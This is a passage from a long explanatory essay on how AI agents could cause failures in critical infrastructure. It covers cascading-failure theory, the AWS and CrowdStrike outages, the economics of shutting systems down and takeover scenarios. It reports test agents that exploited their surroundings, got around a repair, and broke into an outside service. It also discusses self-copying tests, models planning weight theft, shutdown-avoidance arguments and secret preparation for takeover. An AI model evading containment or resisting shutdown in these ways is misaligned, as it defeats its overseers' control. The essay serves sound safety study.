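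OpenAI's findings about its training support her argument. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and some of them were rewarded for results they got that way. This is more direct evidence that training can reward workarounds than outsiders had for Anthropic's models. It also means that stronger containment around the test would not have removed the tendency.

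Others think OpenAI took risks and then blamed its product. Like Mitchell, Nguyen and colleagues object to talk of rogue AI, and they add that investigators who adopt such language could end up making OpenAI's defence for it. They find no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, likewise says that switching off the safeguards was a human decision. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that nobody would marvel at a chemical company's product if it ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood.

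The charge of negligence fits the record up to early July very well. People at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in May and let the tests continue, then let them continue again after the June alert. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. She notes that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to the software service. A separate network would have been more expensive and less convenient, but OpenAI could have built one with existing technology.

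What happened after 7 July is harder to blame on carelessness alone. By then the staff had found the problem and made a repair they believed would work, but the agents got around it within about a day. A more cautious company would have kept the tests switched off until it understood why the agents had built the board. Even so, the episode shows that competently repairing one flaw may not stop agents that are still looking for another.

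Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years. The models, however, had changed. This partly reconciles the two readings, because precautions that were adequate for a weaker model can be negligent for a stronger one. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models, which is consistent with this explanation, though the whole industry may instead have been careless in the same way.

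The choice between the readings matters less for the fourth premise than for what to do next, because OpenAI's staff noticed too late whether they were overwhelmed or careless. If negligence was the main cause, a disconnected network and a rule to stop at the first alert would prevent most repetitions. If the agents' ability and training were the main cause, those measures would only delay a repetition, and developers would also have to change what the models learn. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, told Booth that companies need stronger containment and should also prepare for best practice to fall short.

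A similar episode is less likely at a utility, where an agent would keep its safeguards and probably work alone or in a small team. But OpenAI learned of the attack after the victim did, even though it had security specialists, a working monitoring tool and engineers who knew the models better than anyone. A small water company might have only one engineer on the night shift, who would also have other duties.

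## How a fault spreads through critical networks

If nobody catches an agent's mistake in time, the damage depends on what equipment it reaches and what relies on that equipment. The argument's fifth premise is that faults spread from one critical system to another. Engineers and sociologists studied this long before language models existed, and most of the evidence comes from failures that involved no AI agent.

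### Why the same mistake costs more in infrastructure

A mistake in operational technology can cause physical damage that restoring the old settings won't repair. If an agent at a waterworks shuts a large valve too quickly, the momentum of the water sends a pressure wave back along the pipe, which may burst.

Water, power and phone networks don't close at night as most offices do, so their technicians have less time to install and test updates. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists continuous operation and short testing windows among the conditions that research on AI security often neglects. A utility may have to put an agent to work on its pumps with hardly any chance to test it on them first.

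Some of those pumps will have controllers that are decades old. Leo Simonovich, a vice president at Siemens Energy, expects aging equipment to become a bigger problem. He predicts in the trade magazine POWER that many suppliers will fix security flaws only in current versions of their products, leaving utilities with a glut of unsupported software. Replacing a turbine's unsupported controls is harder than replacing an office laptop because it may mean stopping the turbine.

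Critical services also depend on one another. Phone masts run on electricity, and grid operators use communication links to control distant substations. Water pumps need power, and many power stations need water for cooling. A fault at a waterworks can therefore disrupt a power station, and the loss of electricity can then stop the waterworks' own pumps.

### Normal accidents

In 1979, more than half the core of a reactor melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things had failed, including a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but the combination produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators then made things worse by following their training. The rest of the core might have melted too if someone who arrived two hours later had not taken a fresh look at the problem.

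The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some systems will eventually have accidents even if everybody tries hard to prevent them. He called these "normal accidents" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives two conditions for them. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't observe directly, often because the parts share a component or feed back into each other. The other is tight coupling, in which nobody can delay a step, change the order or improvise a substitute, so a failure in one part quickly reaches the next.

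Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people at least understand what is happening when part of it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can usually replace an absent one. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he pointed out that extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. He wanted people to redesign the most dangerous systems in looser modules or, if they couldn't, to give them up. By 2001 he had added missile defences in space and software failures to his list of newer risks, and these two cover much of "Toy Box Earth".

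Perrow also saw a conflict in how such a system should be run. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions from the centre, where somebody can see the whole system, but complex interaction calls for decisions by the people closest to the equipment, who can make sense of small, odd failures. An AI system could follow every gauge and still act at once, but this may not resolve the conflict, because every part of the plant would then depend on the AI, and Perrow counts such common connections as a source of complexity.

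Researchers at Berkeley thought Perrow was too gloomy. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and at Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran a power grid and a nuclear plant. All three were complex, tightly coupled and dangerous, yet far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted. This school of thought attributes their reliability to constant training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. Perrow replied by citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear defences and found the optimistic one inadequate.

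The two sides are partly answering different questions. Perrow argued that accidents can happen despite good management, while the Berkeley researchers showed that good management can make them very rare. A plant's thirty-year clean record is consistent with both views, so the dispute is hard to settle. Perrow's theory also explains fewer famous disasters than one might expect. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima on bad management, and said complexity and coupling made the disasters worse but did not cause them.

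The Berkeley findings offer hope for AI in infrastructure, but they depend on conditions that may not last. Air traffic controllers learned from decades of experience with equipment that changed slowly. A utility whose supplier replaces the underlying AI model every few months will have much less time to learn how each version fails.

### Two networks that need each other

Physicists have since built simple mathematical models of the coupling Perrow described. The best known is in Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010. The paper compares a single network with a pair of networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them.

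Start with a single network whose nodes have links placed at random. The average number of links per node is k. Some nodes fail, leaving a share p of them. A surviving node keeps working only if it still belongs to the one large connected cluster, because the model treats small cut-off groups as dead. If S is the share of all the original nodes still working, then

S = p × (1 − e^(−k × S))

The term e^(−k × S) is the chance that a node has no link to the working cluster. With k = 4 and half the nodes in that cluster, the chance is about 14%. The equation has a solution above zero only if p is greater than 1/k. For k = 4, the network therefore keeps a large working cluster until only 25% of its nodes are left, and the cluster shrinks gradually as nodes fail.

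Now give every power station one computer that controls it, and let that computer draw its electricity from the same station. If either fails, so does the other. Some power stations fail and take their computers with them, which breaks the computer network into pieces. The computers in the small pieces stop working, so their power stations stop too, and this may split the power network further. The failures go back and forth until nothing more breaks. To survive, a node must have a link to the working cluster in its own network, and its partner must have one in the other network. The bracket therefore appears twice:

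S = p × (1 − e^(−k × S))²

With the same average degree in both networks, the pair collapses when p falls below 2.4554/k. For k = 4, that is about 61%, so a pair cannot survive the loss of 39% of its nodes, while a single network can lose nearly 75%. Solving the two equations for k = 4 also shows how differently the networks fail:

| Nodes left after the first failures | Still working in a single network | Still working in a dependent pair |
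|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

At the threshold, about 31% of the pair's nodes still work, but slightly below it none do. The drop is sudden because the square makes a small cluster unable to sustain itself. Even if no node had failed at the outset, a working cluster of 1% of the nodes would provide enough connections for only about 0.15%, which would support even fewer. Until the collapse, an operator watching the pair would see it get worse fairly steadily and might reasonably expect that to continue.

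Hubs, nodes with very many links, help a single network survive random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that this advantage disappears when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails.

The 61% figure applies only to the model, which is simpler than a real grid. The model has no batteries or diesel generators, so a computer fails as soon as its power station does. It also leaves out repairs, and cut-off areas can never run by themselves, although parts of a real grid sometimes can. These omissions make the model too pessimistic. Other simplifications make it too optimistic. It leaves out electrical load, but when a real power line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload them. The model's first failures are also random, whereas a storm or a shared software fault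 may hit many connected sites together.

Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components*, from 2016, allows small cut-off groups to keep working. In an earlier follow-up, Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin found that the sudden collapse becomes gradual if the networks depend on each other less strongly. This is perhaps the most useful result for a utility, because it suggests that giving some sites their own power and local controls protects those sites and can also make the whole system fail more gradually.

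### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents computing power to a large part of the internet, much of it from data centres in Northern Virginia. Its customers and many of its own services there store information in a database called DynamoDB. Their programs find the database by looking up its address in a kind of directory, and on the night of 19 October 2025 the database's entry in that directory went blank.

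AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the blank entry to two copies of an automatic program that interfered with each other. The program updated the directory, and AWS ran several copies so that one could take over if another failed. One copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it acted, a second copy had installed a much newer plan. The late copy overwrote that plan with its older one. The second copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This removed every address for the database and left the system in a state that the automation could not repair.

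Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. By then the fault had spread. AWS's physical servers have to renew a sort of lease with a management program that needs the database, and many leases had run out. The program tried to renew so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. Customers could not start new servers normally until 10:36 a.m.

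The delay also disrupted the load balancers, which divide traffic among servers. New servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks marked working machines as faulty and removed them. The checks then became overloaded, which triggered a safety mechanism that took more working capacity out of service. Engineers fixed this at 9:36 by turning off the safety mechanism.

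The main outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 in the afternoon, and nearly twelve of those hours came after engineers had repaired the original fault. By AWS's account, nobody acted recklessly. The event closely fits Perrow's description, because two sensible precautions, the spare copies and the health checks, helped to cause or spread it.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates the loss to American companies at $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix sells insurance against such outages, so it has some interest in large figures, but it also monitors more than 7,000 online services and saw disruption at about 30% of them. According to Actuarial Review, another firm, CyberCube, put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million, a range that mainly shows how uncertain these estimates are. People had trouble with games, payment apps, taxis and McDonald's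 orders. Two months later, the outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro lasted nearly as long but affected only one service, so in this case ordinary automation did far more damage than the agent.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The AWS fault began in one place and spread from service to service. The fault in software from the security company CrowdStrike was already on millions of computers before anything triggered it.

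CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for attacks and runs in the core of Windows, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for these files with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This did no harm for nearly five months, because every file that used the template accepted anything in field 21, so the program never tried to read the missing value.

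On 19 July a new file required a particular value in field 21. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had tested the template, but all its test files also accepted anything in field 21. The program that checked new files was written on the assumption that 21 values would be available. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it sent these small files to everybody at once.

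CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected. The file affected about 8.5 million others, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

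Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not restore the computers that had already crashed. Repairing those took much longer, because somebody had to go to each one and fix it by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes (an assumed but plausible figure), 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work, or more than a thousand working years. With technicians working around the world, about 97% of the affected software was running again after five days and 99% after ten.

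Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion across the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Six airlines lost about $860 million between them, while 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million, so the harm depended heavily on how much a company needed its computers that day.

Hospitals were among the worst affected by the CrowdStrike outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, detected by scanning their internet connections. The failed services included 239 that dealt directly with patients, such as systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Of the services whose recovery was timed, 58% returned within six hours and about 8% stayed down for more than two days. The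 internet scans can't show whether any patient was harmed or how well staff coped without the computers.

Unlike the AWS outage, the CrowdStrike outage was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because sending the file to a few thousand machines first would almost certainly have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. A late program and a miscounted list were enough to cause the two outages, without intelligence, a strange goal or any autonomy, so the fifth premise doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

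### What AI could add

AI could make such failures faster. Thapa and colleagues point out that faults often take hours to pass between physical systems, which leaves operators some time to respond, but could spread between AI-controlled systems at the speed of software. An agent that acts every 4 seconds can take 750 actions in the 50 minutes the AWS engineers needed to find their blank entry. Agents trained to persist might also keep retrying failed actions. In the AWS outage, repeated attempts kept the server manager stuck.

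Many copies of an AI system could also share the same fault. Suppose a town's power, water and phone companies each have an AI control system that fails one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three companies fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If the companies instead use the same model, and a tenth of each company's failures come from a defect that affects all three at once, they fail together about every 2.7 years, and no company could discover this from its own records alone.

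CrowdStrike's remedy, releasing changes in stages, would work less well for an AI system. Staged release can catch a file that crashes every computer because the crashes appear within minutes, but a model that misjudges demand only during a severe heatwave could pass every stage of a spring release and then fail everywhere in August.

Shared suppliers create a similar risk even if the companies choose different models. AWS alone has 38% of the cloud infrastructure market, according to the research firm Gartner, as reported by CBS News. Two utilities could use rival AI companies and still lose both systems because both run in the same data centres. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) found that customers can't do much about this, since small firms in particular have little power to negotiate better protection from a dominant provider.

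Finally, an AI system can connect systems that used to be separate. A waterworks might give one agent access to its customer database, the weather forecast and the pumps so it can plan the day's pumping. A wrong entry in the database can then affect the pumps, which was impossible before. The waterworks may also now depend on a distant data centre. In the network model, this is like joining two networks that used to fail separately.

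Thapa and colleagues add that protective AI systems could amplify a disturbance by reacting to one another. The AWS health checks did something similar without any AI. But there is little evidence on failures that AI itself spreads through infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which only 23 dealt with the spread of faults between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack or defend. They say such cascades are difficult to observe. AI might also shorten outages. A good agent could perhaps have found the blank directory entry in one minute instead of 50, provided it could run without the database.

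### When protection, separation and manual control are enough

Infrastructure is built to survive faults. It has protective devices, separate networks and staff who can run things by hand, and it nearly always recovers. *AWS Post-Event Summaries* lists four earlier major failures in Northern Virginia since November 2020, and the region recovered from all of them. Even very dangerous failures usually stop short of disaster. Perrow cites an American government estimate that, over 20 years, 17 chemical releases in the United States could have been as harmful as the Bhopal leak, which killed thousands. None did comparable harm, because each time some other condition was missing, such as a nearby crowd or the wrong wind.

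Protective devices are the strongest support for this objection. A relay on a power line measures the current and disconnects the line before it overheats, whatever the control room's software is doing. This protection works as long as the agent can't change the relay's settings and the designer anticipated that kind of fault. However, relays mainly protect equipment, and may do so by cutting off customers. If one line disconnects and its load moves to the next, that line may disconnect too. The blackout grows, but the lines remain intact, so power can return in hours or days instead of the months it may take to replace large equipment.

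Separating systems also limits how far a fault spreads, if the separation is complete. During the AWS outage, servers that were already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy, and most services in other regions kept working. But for over an hour, customers of one data service could not use a common type of login in any region, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Most water companies presumably know their networks less well than AWS knows its own, so a utility that believes its pump controls are separate should test this by disconnecting them for an afternoon and seeing what stops. Simonovich also recommends dividing networks into segments and granting each user or program only the permissions it needs, so that a fault or an intruder can't get far.

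Manual operation requires equipment that still has local controls and staff who remember how to use them. Staff who rarely work by hand lose the skill. Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, but Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work this way and that periods without computers are associated with more medical errors.

Restarting equipment by hand also requires enough people, and a shared fault does the most harm when there are too few. Suppose the company with 1,000 pumping stations has ten crews, and each crew needs an hour to reach a station and start it by hand. If one station stops, customers may never notice. If all 1,000 stop together, the crews need 100 hours of nonstop work. If the tanks held enough water for one day, about three quarters of the stations would still be stopped when the water ran out.

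## Why a system that others depend on is hard to switch off

In "Toy Box Earth", a story in Communications of the ACM, Professor Skinner says of Th1nk, "We wouldn't dare stop it," but the story never explains what she fears. She might fear that Th1nk would retaliate, but she could just as well fear that aircraft would lose air traffic control if it were shut down. The argument's sixth premise, that stopping a system is slow or so harmful that people hesitate, holds in both cases, but the remedies differ. A system that resists calls for better design or stronger controls, but neither would help an airport that can't land planes without the system.

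### A system that resists

A machine could resist shutdown without having any survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves unless their designers counteracted the tendency. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being switched off scores very badly against that goal because the robot can then play no more chess. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

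Russell and three colleagues turned this into a small mathematical game in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and wait for her to allow or stop it. Say the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). Waiting is worth 8, because she stops the plan if it is bad. So a robot that aims to benefit her but is unsure what would does better by letting her switch it off. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about its plan. If she presses the switch at random, waiting is worth only 2, and the robot does better to act at once. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

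Bollinger and colleagues cite 2025 test results in which leading models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, but not the whole process.

"The Off-Switch Game" sets the value of switching the robot off at zero and compares the robot's plan with that. In a hospital or a control room, switching it off may itself be a disaster, so even a fairly bad plan can be better than switching it off. A sensible person with a working switch then won't press it, and the robot doesn't have to resist to stay on.

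### The price of stopping

A grid company learns that the AI system balancing its network may have a serious defect. Stopping the system will cost $50 million for certain, in lost supply and emergency power. Carrying on costs nothing if the suspicion is wrong and $1 billion if it is right. (All these figures are invented.) If p is the chance of the large loss, carrying on costs p × $1 billion on average. A company that wants the lowest average cost therefore stops only if

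p > cost of stopping / possible loss = $50 million / $1 billion = 5%

On these figures, an engineer who puts the chance of losing a billion dollars at 3% would be right to advise the company to carry on. If a manual fallback cut the cost of stopping to $5 million, the threshold for stopping would fall to 0.5%, and her estimate would be six times that. The fallback doesn't make the AI system any safer, but it lets the company shut the system down on weaker evidence, which is usually the only kind available early on.

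The threshold can also rise. If the company is worth only $200 million, it can't lose more than that, and its customers and the public bear the rest of the damage. The company's own threshold is then 25%, five times what it would be if it had to pay for all the damage.

A company that decides month by month whether to switch off a system for repair may never do it, even when it should. Suppose the system has a 4% chance each month of causing a $1 billion loss, and a one-off repair costing $50 million in downtime would remove that risk. The repair is worth its cost only if the chance of the loss is above 5%. The risk in any one month is below that, so the company never stops, but over a year the chance of the loss is about 39%. The company should compare the cost of the repair with the risk over the whole period that the repair would cover. For one year, any risk above roughly 0.43% a month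 would justify stopping.

Real operators often have options between running a system as it is and switching it off. The company could let the system propose changes but not make them, which would probably cost much less than switching it off. The company would then need people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

### How the price rises

An organization can become dependent on a system without deciding to. A waterworks might have twelve operators who can run the pumps by hand, and need six of them to do so around the clock. If two retire each year and their replacements learn only the AI system, exactly six will be left after three years, and a year later the waterworks will no longer be able to staff manual operation. The AI system may have worked perfectly the whole time, so the accounts won't show that stopping it has become far more expensive. The remaining operators will also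 be out of practice, a problem Bainbridge warned about.

Skills can start to disappear even before the automation works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training people to do it and workers stop learning it. A young technician has little reason to spend two years learning to run pumps by hand if she expects the job to be gone in three. If enough technicians decide not to learn, the waterworks will need the AI system whether or not it is ready.

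The old control panel takes up a wall and needs spare parts that hardly anyone makes, so removing it saves money every year. Other organisations may also start to rely on the new system. For instance, a power supplier might plan around the agent's pumping forecasts, and a factory might time its water use by them. Stopping the agent would then disrupt businesses that never chose it. *Un-unpluggability*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this dependence makes a shutdown more disruptive and also gives everyone who would lose by it a reason to oppose it.

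People also check a useful system less. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This finding is based on published research and 14 expert interviews, not measurements, but it is consistent with experiments on automation bias. A company whose staff have stopped looking for faults will probably underestimate the chance of a loss, just as it takes a higher chance to justify switching the system off.

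RAND Europe warns that the loss of skills and reliance on a few suppliers may be hard to detect until after a disruption. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how the same process could spread across a whole economy through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", until people can no more switch off their AI systems than their power grids. It calls this entanglement irreversible, which is probably too strong. A utility with enough money can rebuild a control room and retrain its staff, but that takes a few years, which is too long in an emergency.

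### Going back to manual control

The best-documented returns to manual control followed cyber-attacks, not failures of AI agents. Late on 18 March 2019, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, hit Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium makers. The company cut the links between its plants and switched to manual work wherever it could. By the next day, its smelters in Norway, Qatar and Brazil were all being run manually, according to Fortune (2019).

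Plants that shape aluminium into finished products did worse. They couldn't connect to their production systems, and some had to stop for a time, according to BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record*. Workers could still run machines, but the critical problem, the finance chief explains in BusinessLive's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019), was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it.

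*Ransomware taught key lessons*, by the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, reports that a company hit by ransomware switched to manual work in about a day, but took weeks and months to build a secure computer system to replace the old one. Staff used pen and paper to tell colleagues not to turn on their PCs. Most factories could keep working because the office network didn't run production directly, but they couldn't have gone on for long without customer lists and order books. The office and control-system networks may not have been fully separate, since MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the ransomware reached both.

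Hydro's recipes existed as records, so the company could hope to restore them. An AI system that works out new pump settings each morning may leave no recipe to restore. A waterworks that wants to be able to run by hand would need to keep a simple set of settings that people can follow, even if those settings waste some electricity.

Small utilities have also managed to switch to manual operation. In 2024, ransomware forced a treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, to do so, according to Nitzsche's *From Compliance To Resilience*, an article republished by the control-equipment maker ABB. In Texas, attackers tampered with the controls at several water plants, and one town's system overflowed before its operators regained manual control.

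These cases are encouraging evidence about today's plants, but much weaker evidence about a plant whose staff have never worked without an AI system. BTW Media reasonably considers manual operation a real safeguard only if a company has designed and rehearsed it and knows its limits, and otherwise considers it emergency labour.

### "Just unplug it"

Officials at Britain's Foreign Office once asked whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. *Un-unpluggability*, a paper that developed from the answer, distinguishes a system's motive to avoid shutdown from the practical obstacles to shutting it down.

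The officials' solution of pulling the plug works well for an agent running on one computer in a pump house. Whoever does it should still check where the agent left the valves and whether it had started jobs on other machines. Unplugging one computer would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere, but most of the errors described so far don't involve copying.

The most capable models run as services in many data centres, so cutting the power at one of them doesn't stop the service. Engineers work hard to remove any single point whose failure would stop a service, and *Un-unpluggability* notes that they even plan for somebody cutting the power to some of the machines. The company in charge can still send a command to stop every copy if it knows where they all are. OpenAI did not know this after the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that has published a model's files for anyone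 to download can't recall the copies.

A company must also be willing to switch its system off. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book warning of human extinction, argues that companies hate to turn off a source of revenue. It says that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they found reasons to dismiss each incident and kept the models online. The record is a little better than this, since OpenAI and Anthropic did eventually step in after the incidents of 2026. But those incidents mostly arose in tests, which no customers were paying for and no hospital depended on.

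When hospitals or grids rely on an AI system, its developer may be able to shut it down but have good reason to hesitate. Suppose a developer's model serves 1,000 hospitals and utilities. A shutdown would cost $100,000 at each of the 950 customers with a fallback and $20 million at each of the 50 without one. The total is about $1.1 billion, more than 90% of it from the 50 customers without a fallback. If a suspected defect could do $10 billion of damage, a developer that counted everybody's costs would wait to shut the model down until the chance of that damage reached 11%. If all 1,000 customers had fallbacks, it would do so at 1%. A few unprepared customers can therefore keep a dangerous system running for everybody else, which is a reason for regulators to require fallbacks rather than leave the choice to each customer.

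Organizations that depend on a system may also disagree about whether to switch it off. A hospital unprepared for a shutdown would have good reason to fight it, perhaps in court, while a prepared hospital nearby might already have disconnected. *Un-unpluggability* predicts that emotional attachment to AI companions will create as much pressure against shutdown as economic dependence does. That seems unlikely for a model that only controls pumps, but quite possible if the same model also talks to millions of people every evening.

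### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI system planning it or seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because institutions need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator relies on human police who might refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, a company or government could neglect people without much harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that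 live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

The people at the waterworks come to need the AI system. In this larger scenario, the institutions also stop needing the people, so threatening to strike gives workers little leverage.

Competition drives the process, as it does when firms widen an AI system's access, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The obvious remedies may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* likens this to a shell game because each fix is reasonable alone but puts more strain on whichever institution still has to keep humans in power.

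In the milder outcome, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI agent could cause a similar loss of influence even if it had the right goal, people's welfare, because it would have reason to manage their veto. In both cases, people keep their formal authority, but it no longer has any effect.

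All this is a projection. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60% for more than a century, so by that measure the process had not begun.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that a lone individual has always been almost powerless against a society united against him, but that societies seldom unite like this. It also sees no reason why American and Chinese AI systems should collude against people, and expects "checks and balances forever". This largely misses the argument, which requires only that many organisations respond separately to the same incentives, without colluding. The post's point that AI may be cheap and widely owned is stronger, because people who own useful AI systems would keep some bargaining power.

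*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues in more detail against the claim that all of humanity would lose control. Even if nobody earns wages, somebody owns the companies and collects the income, and governments can tax it, so the likelier result is that a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power. The post's guess is that a scenario in which everybody loses power, even though AI systems do what their makers want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a good objection, but the great majority of people would still lose power if a small group held nearly all of it.

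The same post argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with the help of powerful AI. This is true only if responding doesn't become harder in the meantime. The waterworks had three years to train new operators, and it lost the ability to run by hand because nothing went wrong in those years.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, some people organise and fight back, sometimes well before what they fear happens. Customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly cause upheaval. This makes it hard to believe that people would lose power smoothly and without opposition. But resistance may fail, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about where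 people's influence comes from, those who want to resist would do better to start while employers and governments still need them.

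## From local failure to catastrophe

If a town can't switch off its water company's AI system, the town may suffer badly, but most of the world won't be affected. Writers on catastrophic risk have tried to explain how such damage could spread to a whole country or to everybody. Their accounts start from fairly similar systems, but some also assume a sudden leap in the system's ability, while others assume careless organisations or years of smaller harms. How believable each account is depends mostly on these added assumptions.

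### A sudden leap in ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, set out a stark early scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). An AI that thinks far faster and better than people has only an internet connection. It works out how to design useful proteins, orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories, and uses money or deception to get somebody to mix them. This produces a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. After about a week, the AI no longer needs human hands. It isn't hostile to people, but it can use the atoms they are made of for something else.

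Power stations and factories hardly matter in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the AI finds a way around them. It therefore needs much less access than a grid controller has, but far more ability, because its designs must work with almost no experiments. One step of the scenario partly came true in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, but no molecular factories followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since AlphaFold can't order anything or trick anybody, but it suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the later steps.

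Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a longer version of the sudden route. People first build an AI that depends on them. It becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself. It then prepares in secret, perhaps behaving well so that nobody interferes, and acts openly once people can't stop it. By then it has what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to give it complete control of the world.

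The secret preparation is the hardest part. The AI must have a long-term aim, know that people would oppose it, and avoid giving itself away until the preparation is complete. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far short of this. They left about 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI's staff could read.

### Many routes to the same outcome

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that disaster doesn't depend on any one such scenario, because any of several could cause it. Sotala also argued that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. It would need only a "major strategic advantage", enough to cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more.

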